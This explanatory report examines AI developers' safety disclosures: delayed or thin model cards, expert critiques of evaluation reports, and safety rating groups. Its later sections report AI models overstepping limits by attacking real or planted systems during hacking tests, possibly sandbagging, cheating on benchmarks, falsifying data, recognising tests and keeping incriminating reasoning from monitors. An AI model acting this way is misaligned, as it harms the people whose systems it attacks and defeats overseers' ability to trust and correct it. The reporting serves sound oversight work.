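AI evaluation already has some of these problems. In September 2026 the leading companies called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, responded in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) by calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A month later, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. METR then disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic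 had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The evaluators have critics as well. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many of the Forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and staff. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticizes the Forum's independence standard, whose employment check overlooks recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. It also points out that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. Such ties don't make any particular finding wrong, but they are a reason for a policymaker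 choosing between readers and auditors to ask which audit is on offer, and at what level.

### Published claims as material for an audit

On a middle view, readers are not auditors, but publication is still very valuable because it gives formal auditors claims to check. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes designing evaluations to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's public and private documents to detect selective disclosure, which is possible only if the company has published some. An auditor who finds five scores in Tarn's files and one in its card would know to ask why the card reports only one.

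Readers can also show auditors where to look. An AAL-2 audit costs a million dollars or more and still examines only samples. If three statisticians have complained about Tarn's biology score and several security researchers have found nothing wrong with its section on cyberattacks, an auditor would be sensible to open the biology logs first. The auditor can then find out whether the score is wrong, which the statisticians could only suspect.

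Letting published claims set the agenda is risky because the developer wrote them. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining whatever is most legible, even when something else is riskier. If Tarn's card never mentions the stronger model that its staff use, no reader will complain about that model and auditors will have no claim about it to verify. Auditors therefore need the freedom to choose their own tests and investigate what the card leaves out. They also need access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still choosing their own evaluators and negotiating the terms, so readers could raise a good question about a system card with no assurance that anyone with access would look into it.

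## Late, thin and missing model cards, and what criticism achieved

Noticing that a document is missing should be the easiest of an auditor's four tasks for outsiders. They had many chances to do this in 2025, when several frontier developers released models with late safety reports, very short ones, or none at all.

When outsiders complain, a company may publish the missing document. It may also change its practice and publish the next model's report on time without anyone asking. A change of practice is far more useful, because otherwise somebody has to complain about every release.

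### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Journalists and campaigners followed Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro for five months, which makes it the best-documented case.

- 25 March: Google released the model, labelled "experimental", for anyone to use free of charge, and published no information about safety tests. Within days, according to TIME, everyone with a free account could use it, which meant hundreds of millions of people.
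- 2 April: A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming".
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. Google would publish a card at the production launch.
- 9 April: Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set the missing card against Google's promises at the White House and in Seoul. Google had not answered their questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.
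- 16 April: Google published a model card, 22 days after the release. By then it was calling the model a "preview".
- 17 April: Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at CDT, called the card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". The card had six pages, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, though TIME counted eight.
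- 28 April: Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests, 34 days after the release. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
- Late June: Google published a longer report, about three months after the release.
- 29 August: Sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter that PauseAI released.

The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

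The request about deployment targeted the word "experimental", a label Google had used before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's dated list, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote explaining that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

Google denied breaking any commitment. Its spokesperson told TIME that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. Google had given it earlier versions of Gemini, but told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the denial would probably assume that the institute had tested the model before its release.

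Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text sets a deadline in days, and under the Seoul text, companies are to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Even PauseAI accused Google of violating only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI was right on its stronger charge, that Google had not kept its promise to explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing risks. One sentence would have been enough, but Google took five months to give the explanation, despite direct questions from reporters, and then gave it in a statement to a magazine.

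### How much the critics caused

The critics can claim some credit for these documents, though less than the order of events suggests. A week before Fortune's article appeared, Google told Fortune that a card was coming, so it would probably have published one anyway. But Doshi had tied the card to the production launch, and Google published it while the model was still a preview, so the pressure may have brought it forward.

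The 17 pages that Google published on 28 April look more like a response to criticism. The 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) still stated Google's policy of publishing a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. Yet Google gave details of specific tests well before then, only eleven days after Bankston complained that they were missing.

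Bankston had also suggested another explanation, that Google might not have finished testing. If so, Google added the extra pages once the tests were done, and his complaint had little influence. Google says it tested the model before release. An auditor could settle this by checking the dates on the test logs, but Bankston had no access to them.

The letter, or the questions reporters asked because of it, more plausibly led Google to disclose new facts about its testing. Google had earlier failed to answer a media request about government testing, but it now told TIME that three of its outside testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also disclosed when the British institute had received the model. Readers could not have learned these facts from the model card. However, Google's public statement took up none of the letter's three requests.

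Outsiders also preserved the record. Google's list now shows that the company last updated the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on 27 June 2025, but not that the model went 22 days without a card. PauseAI could reconstruct the sequence partly because the Internet Archive had saved copies of the card on 17 April and 2 May. Without such records, a company can revise a thin document and leave later readers with the impression that the full version was always there.

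### An exemption at OpenAI and a short card at Meta

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. TIME contrasts this with GPT-5 and other later launches, which had same-day reports. Press criticism is at best one possible cause of the improvement, because Google's critics were only just starting to organise when most of the improvement began, and OpenAI had published prompt reports before.

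When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and OpenAI published a report on them the same week.

OpenAI could fairly argue that no report was due, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available. But Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, which it judged to be below the level that would make the model unsafe to release. GPT-4.1 might have crossed that level, and outsiders had no way to tell. A page comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 on the relevant tests would have answered much of their concern.

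The complaints did not get them that page. In late August, more than four months after the release, Nolan still listed the missing report among the industry's lapses. Outsiders are in a weak position when a developer decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models, because they can't point to a document it promised but didn't deliver.

Meta published a card for Llama 4 within days of the model's release in April 2025, but AI safety experts criticised it as short and thin. Kahn and Nolan found it about as limited as Google's six-page card. Nolan described it similarly in August, which suggests that the criticism had not led Meta to expand it. A thin card is harder to criticise than a missing one, since no commitment specifies how many pages or which scores are enough. The thin card also did less harm than it would have at Google, because anyone can download Llama 4 and test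 it, although that doesn't reveal what Meta found before the release.

### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. Nolan (2025) pointed this out eight days later in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's first model card, published alongside a risk management framework, is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release.

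Once the card was published, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* found it disappointing and the framework worse. To guard against misaligned models, xAI had set a limit of 50% on how often a model could be dishonest on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and reported that xAI had not replied.

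xAI went on to publish the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November 2025 and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the following April. The second covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. xAI had published no card before the summer of 2025, so this was a change of practice. Public embarrassment plausibly helped to start it, since it began before California's SB 53 took effect. The law could instead explain everything xAI published in 2026. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, says the company published its current framework to comply with SB 53.

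SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, runs to about 27 pages and has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), self-harm and dishonesty. The Grok 4.6 card is longer, at about 40 pages, but covers nearly the same safety topics. These documents don't support one account's claim that Grok had no extensive card until Grok 4.6, in August 2026.

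The trade site Forkast reported, wrongly or at least hastily, that Grok 4.6 had no formal model card, and said it had found the same gap with Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and the Grok 4.6 card are both dated 12 August. That date doesn't prove when the card went online, so Forkast's writer may have looked a few hours too early. Similarly, TIME wrote on 29 August 2025 that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, although the Grok 4 card is dated nine days earlier.

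So outsiders can get even the easiest of the four tasks wrong. These errors are easy to correct, because anyone can look for the document, but a regulator or rating group that relied on press reports of a missing card would sometimes penalise a company unfairly.

Length is also a poor measure of what a reader gets. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities and indicate where it is most useful. About 20 pages cover coding, office work, engineering and similar uses, and about 11 cover safety. Other developers could copy the card's changelog, though. Five days after the release, SpaceXAI corrected its results on four tests, including one on self-harm and one on hacking, and listed the corrections at the front of the card, so readers can see that the figures changed without having to search for an archived copy.

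### Google after the letter

Google launched its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, and its list gives the same date for the model card. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it was including "more essential information" than in previous cards. That month it also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks.

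Google seems to have continued publishing its model cards on time. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, counted the releases of Google's smaller, cheaper models up to early September. Google's list of model cards also shows exactly 106 days between the Gemini 3.5 Flash card on 19 May and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card on 2 September, so the cards appear to have come out with the models.

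Criticism is a plausible cause of this change. The improvement came less than three months after the lawmakers' letter and met their request for timely reports in practice, though not as a stated policy. But California's governor had signed SB 53 in September 2025, so Google also knew it would soon be legally required to publish. The two explanations are hard to separate, partly because lawmakers who want a transparency law can use episodes like Gemini 2.5 Pro to argue for one. Bankston had made that argument in April 2025, when he told Fortune that lawmakers would need to set requirements "that the companies can't shirk".

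The lawmakers had less success in getting Google to name its testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the Gemini 3 documents, complained that Google still did not identify the outside organisations that had tested the model. He pointed out that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts Google reported about their work. Google had given TIME three names in August when a reporter pressed, so it could evidently disclose some of them.

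### The missing report for Gemini 3.5

In July 2026, commentators complained that Gemini 3.5 had no safety report comparable to its predecessor's. Google's pages show the complaint was partly correct.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) was published on time, on 19 May. It is seven pages long and refers the reader to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, known limitations and safety policies. For severe risks, Google relied on tests of a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any of the thresholds Google calls critical capability levels. Google judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in these areas and was therefore "also unlikely" to reach one. It ran additional tests only on cyberattacks, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an early-warning level there, and concluded that 3.5 Flash was still below the threshold. The card gives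 no scores for any of this.

That is much less than Google published for Gemini 3 Pro, a flagship model. The commentators were comparing a report on Google's most capable model with a card for a smaller one. In July, Google had no flagship 3.5 model to report on. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* described Gemini 3.5 Pro as still not publicly available, and Shao reported in September that Google's flagship had not appeared.

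A narrower complaint about Google's reasoning would have been fair. Google argued, much as OpenAI had for GPT-4.1, that it did not need to test 3.5 Flash as fully because it had tested a more capable model. Google at least wrote the argument down, so readers can question its assumptions, such as that a newer model Google praises for coding and for working as an agent adds nothing to the risk of cyberattacks. Bankston had anticipated this problem in April 2025, when he worried that a full report "once per model family" would leave specialised versions, such as those tuned for coding or cybersecurity, without published results of their own, even though they can behave very differently from the original.

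The complaint about Gemini 3.5 does not seem to have changed anything. Google's list still gives 19 May as the latest date for the 3.5 Flash card, so the company has not expanded it. The next full report came with the next generation, Gemini 4. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Thirteen days later, the company published a model card, a blog post on safety (Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026) and a report of more than 90 pages. The 13 days of limited access would not count as a delay under the definition the lawmakers had asked for, in which deployment begins when the public can use a model.

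Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card did not mention external testing. The commentators who complained in July probably didn't prompt Google to write the report, since it had also written a separate one for Gemini 3 Pro eight months earlier.

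## What expert readers have found wrong inside the reports

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accepted the figures in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but questioned whether the companies' conclusions followed from them. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he concluded that the companies usually gave their test results without explaining why those results meant the models were safe, and rarely stated what result would have changed their minds.

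OpenAI judged that its models, including the reasoning model o3, were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, but were not there yet. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was close to its ceiling, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. Those scores look like evidence that o3 was dangerous, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought otherwise. It may have had a good reason. Perhaps o3 knew the answers but couldn't have guided a beginner through weeks of real laboratory work. Without a written explanation, though, critics can't check OpenAI's reasoning.

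Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the sections on hacking. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges, yet its Deep Research tool solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never said what score would count as sufficient. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no score. Since Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, Opus 4's score must have been high. Google DeepMind did better because its hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, though it too gave no threshold, whereas Tarn, the invented developer, gave a number.

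### Scores that rose when somebody tried harder

Stein-Perlman also thought many of the scores were too low because the companies had not tried hard enough to bring out their models' full ability. He called his examples cherry-picked, since the companies published too little for a systematic comparison.

One example comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research and engineering tasks, on which a score of 1 corresponds very roughly to the work of a human expert. On a subset of the tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the two testers' scores for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, possibly for a good reason, and thought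 the company should have explained the difference.

In another example, Meta tested whether its models could exploit flaws in software. The models scored low, and Meta concluded that they were not dangerous. Other researchers then repeated the tests, letting the model reason step by step and use tools. On one set of tests, according to Stein-Perlman, the score rose from 5% to 100%. He argues that Meta's tests could not have shown that the model was safe, though he doesn't think it was in fact dangerous.

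Google DeepMind had a single test of whether its model could do AI research and development. It first gave the model one attempt and reported a score of about 0.15, then later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing more attempts can raise a score this much. If a model succeeds on 15% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸). The higher figure matters to users who can easily recognise a good answer, for example by checking whether a program runs faster, because they can keep the best of eight, while other users will get something closer to the lower figure.

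Nobody could have measured any of these gaps from a single report. METR had run RE-Bench itself and published the result, so Stein-Perlman could compare it with Anthropic's. In Meta's case, other researchers could rerun the tests, and Google DeepMind corrected its own figure.

Outside experts can find a flaw just by reading a report when the company publishes its results in detail. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) describes an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI divided the work into five stages, from choosing a threat to releasing it. Experts with GPT-4 did better at every stage, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. It had treated the stages as five separate tests and applied a standard correction, which divides the significance threshold for each test by five (from the usual 0.05 to 0.01, say). Chan,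 a model evaluations researcher, argued that the stages were parts of one task. When the stages were combined, the experts' gains were significant.

The correction makes sense for finding out which stages GPT-4 helps with, but the safety question was whether it helps overall, and Chan's method is better for answering that. He needed only OpenAI's results for each stage to make the argument, so he could do it without access to the company.

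### A checklist for biology tests

Stein-Perlman was one critic choosing his own examples, but a more systematic study in October 2025 reached a similar conclusion about the same generation of models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Righetti and others had written STREAM for reporting chemical and biological tests. The three reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025.

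STREAM's 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how its makers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other scores for comparison, and how the company interpreted the results. For most of the tests, two of the authors independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

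Taken together, the three reports did fairly well, with 16 of 23 criteria at least partly met by one or more of them. But no single test met that many. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied to it, the best in the o3 report met 11 of 20, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things, so each could have improved its report a good deal by including what the others did. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores.

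No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is also Stein-Perlman's main complaint. Anthropic came closest to avoiding it by publishing thresholds for many of its tests, but it didn't explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, a set the company could revise later. OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally, so publishing them would have taken little extra work.

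Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Acting as informal auditors, Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the virology comparison favors Gemini because the humans took a harder version of the test.

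The virology result for o3 was harder to interpret. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1, which suggests no progress, but it had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. Because OpenAI disclosed the format, a specialist could have suspected this, but would have needed a rerun to check.

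The study covers three reports from one season and a single kind of test. It excludes trials with human volunteers and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from a model, which may be better evidence than quizzes. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Mowshowitz's readings, and whether the fault survived into 2026

Mowshowitz wrote most of the detailed public criticism of 2026 cards cited here, but he also gives credit. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), his November review of an OpenAI card, he praised the company for admitting that its model had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and for plainly reporting that the models had become easier to jailbreak.

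He has read so many cards that he can compare them. Reviewing an earlier OpenAI model in *GPT-5.6*, he noted that much of what Anthropic publishes was missing. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, he noticed that Anthropic now used Claude for most of its evaluation of Claude, with little or no human supervision.

Mowshowitz also checks whether results that should move together do so. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 60% on a test of creative biology, up from 52% for its predecessor. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, he asked why the scores on the dangerous biology tests had not also risen. The model might have been underperforming on purpose, or the tests might measure different skills, but readers can't tell which from the card alone.

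The Opus 4.6 card is also a good place to look for the fault that Stein-Perlman found. Anthropic's framework required stronger measures if the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily have ruled this out if the model had scored below certain thresholds, but it acknowledged that the model had roughly reached them. It therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. By Anthropic's final count, none of them believed that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a related Anthropic risk report, likewise identifies the survey as the main basis for the company's judgement.

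This is better than the 2025 reports, since readers at least know what the conclusion is based on. But Mowshowitz found no number in the card for how many employees would have had to answer yes to change Anthropic's decision. He also objected that Anthropic had asked the employees whether replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is too high to rule replacement out, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

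The count fell to zero only after Anthropic followed up with five of the 16, who had first answered that such a replacement was likely within three months or already possible. Anthropic contacted them because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Mowshowitz wondered whether the conversations had reminded them how much depended on their answer. Both explanations are plausible. An auditor could read the messages, interview the five, and ask whether anyone had also questioned the eleven whose answers suited Anthropic.

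In Anthropic's defence, less depended on the survey than this suggests. The company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard its framework sets for the higher level. It said it didn't want its compliance to rest on such subjective judgements, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that the process would not reliably give the right answer for the next one.

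OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is a clearer case of the old fault. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) criticizes its section on AI self-improvement for reporting higher scores on every test without explaining how to interpret them or what score would require a reaction. The problem no longer arises for hacking, because OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold there and so didn't have to explain why high scores were compatible with low risk. Two critical readings can't show how common the fault still is, but it clearly survived into 2026.

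### The claim that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned

Astra's card is also an example of critics having a good point and the developer responding. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym attacked the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. So when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it wanted to show that the new model behaved better. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "our most aligned model".

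Mowshowitz objected that the evidence didn't support OpenAI's claims about alignment. By his account, OpenAI had called Astra the most aligned model available from anyone, although the card compares it only with OpenAI's own models, chiefly its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch page's wording is narrower, so that objection doesn't apply to it, but his broader complaint does. He thought OpenAI should have claimed only that Astra raised fewer flags and scored better on a set of tests.

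Mowshowitz also questioned OpenAI's most striking result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second target planted in the surrounding test system. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. (The launch page gives 48%, perhaps because it covers other effort settings.) Astra never attacked it. Mowshowitz took this as a warning, because a model that recognised the trap would also leave the target alone. In about half of its runs, Astra had written in its reasoning about how it would be graded, and OpenAI warns in the card that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

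A critic replied that Mowshowitz would have found any number alarming. Mowshowitz answered that he would have welcomed a fall of 50% to 75%, and that only a larger one made him suspicious. That addresses the objection, but the cut-off seems arbitrary, and a model that had truly learned to respect limits would also score zero. Because the result fits both explanations, it is weak evidence on its own.

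*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra improved most on tests resembling the July incident and less in more realistic settings. The card's figures support this. In simulated office work, harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 8.0% with Sol to 3.0% with Astra under the default instructions, and in simulated coding work at OpenAI the more serious flags fell by 53%. OpenAI might have trained away a few specific behaviours and left their cause in place. However, an easy test will also show a larger improvement than a hard one, so the pattern is weak evidence of this.

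Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques in development long before the incident, and that the trap was unlike anything in Astra's reinforcement learning. Chen conceded that the company should have explained this better in the card and called that "a miss". On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to specify which tests it had built after training and how the trap related to training. It also added that a zero "does not establish" that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. Mowshowitz had complained that OpenAI could measure only the thoughts about grading that Astra wrote down, and the revised section labels them "verbalized", as Mowshowitz had suggested.

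OpenAI's change log doesn't credit any critic, but Chen's admission makes it hard to doubt that the criticism led to the revisions. Within a week, the card had a better explanation and more honest caveats, but it still calls Astra "better aligned" than Sol.

Nobody could tell by reading whether Astra had learned to behave well or only to avoid getting caught. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, suggested that settling this would require OpenAI to release more about its training methods and allow outside review. For example, an auditor could check Chen's statement about the trap against the training records, whereas readers have only Chen's word.

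Even access to a model might not be enough to judge it. Apollo Research tested Astra for OpenAI and found very little misbehaviour, but did not consider this substantial evidence either way because it had little time and Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test. Britain's AI Security Institute learned more by giving Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulated world. Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade internet access. The institute could not tell how much Astra did this because it believed the world was simulated. OpenAI included these findings in the card, so readers could compare them with OpenAI's own result of zero.

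### Corrections by the companies, and errors by the readers

Some errors in Astra's published results were found in other ways. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page from release day. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with a factual error, was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate.

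The card should have helped readers judge that explanation, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that it contained "barely any details" of the test, not even the number of questions. If there were 100 questions, the two rates would mean about four wrong answers and two, a difference chance could easily produce, but if there were 10,000, they would mean 420 and 200, which chance could not plausibly explain. STREAM recommends reporting the number of questions in every chemical and biological test, and that number would be just as useful here.

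The companies found other errors that readers could not have caught. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic lowered one of Opus 4.6's general-knowledge scores from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection program caught three more cases of the model cheating, which required searching the transcripts. To their credit, both companies listed the changes at the front of their cards, but outsiders can't know how many errors the companies missed.

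Readers also make mistakes. Apollo had checked how often models falsified data in a simulated research task, and both Mowshowitz and the LessWrong post give Astra's rate as 0.17%. For Sol, Mowshowitz gives 36% and the post gives 0.36%. At least one of them is wrong. Astra's rate would be about 1/200 of Sol's by Mowshowitz's figure, but about half of it by the post's. The post also says the less serious flags in OpenAI's coding simulation were almost equally common with both models, whereas the card gives 13.62% for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Readers can catch that second mistake only if they check the post against the card.

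## What rating groups can score from public documents

Few people will read Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary on a system card. Rating groups condense many documents into a score, so that journalists, investors and legislators can compare companies quickly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores the frameworks of twelve companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives the latest results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their main models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices more broadly.

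### From criteria to a score

A rater first has to decide what a good company would do. SaferAI adapted principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the decisions about them. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and within a group SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

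The rater then chooses which evidence to use. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published. The later study used only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and could score higher for that reason alone.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for a partial treatment, 75% for substantial detail and 100% for an exemplary one. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One SaferAI researcher scored three of the groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with supporting quotations, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage. Stelling and colleagues don't mention letting companies reply before publication. Reed and colleagues, who scored biology tests against the STREAM checklist, sent their judgements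 to the companies first.

The Future of Life Institute leaves more to judgement. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and companies can answer a 35-question survey before grading begins. Seven outside experts then award letter grades in the areas they know, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades. It publishes the evidence but keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace the reasons for a C+.

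| Rating | What it scores | Evidence | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's study (Stelling and colleagues) | Commitments in 12 safety frameworks | The frameworks alone | From 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford HAI) | What 13 companies disclose about their flagship models | Company disclosures, set out in a report on each company | December 2025: average 40 out of 100 |
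| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Safety practices of nine companies | Mainly public documents, with outside benchmarks, news reports and survey answers from five companies | July 2026: grades from F to C+ |

These differences in method change the rankings. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework made firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither rating alone shows which company is safer.

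### Twelve frameworks, and none above 34%

Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's study, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, and Cohere was last with 8%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, but it still had a conflict of interest in rating the company.

SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that industries with decades of practice might meet, and frontier AI has had only a few years, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. A more useful figure is 54%, three times the median, which a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Some competitor has already made each of these commitments, which undercuts the excuse that they are impractical, at least individually.

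None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.

The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which underwent a major revision in February 2026. SaferAI has also updated its ratings since the study, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute. The study's figures are therefore better evidence of what frameworks tend to omit than of which company leads now.

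### A fall in transparency, partly from new rules

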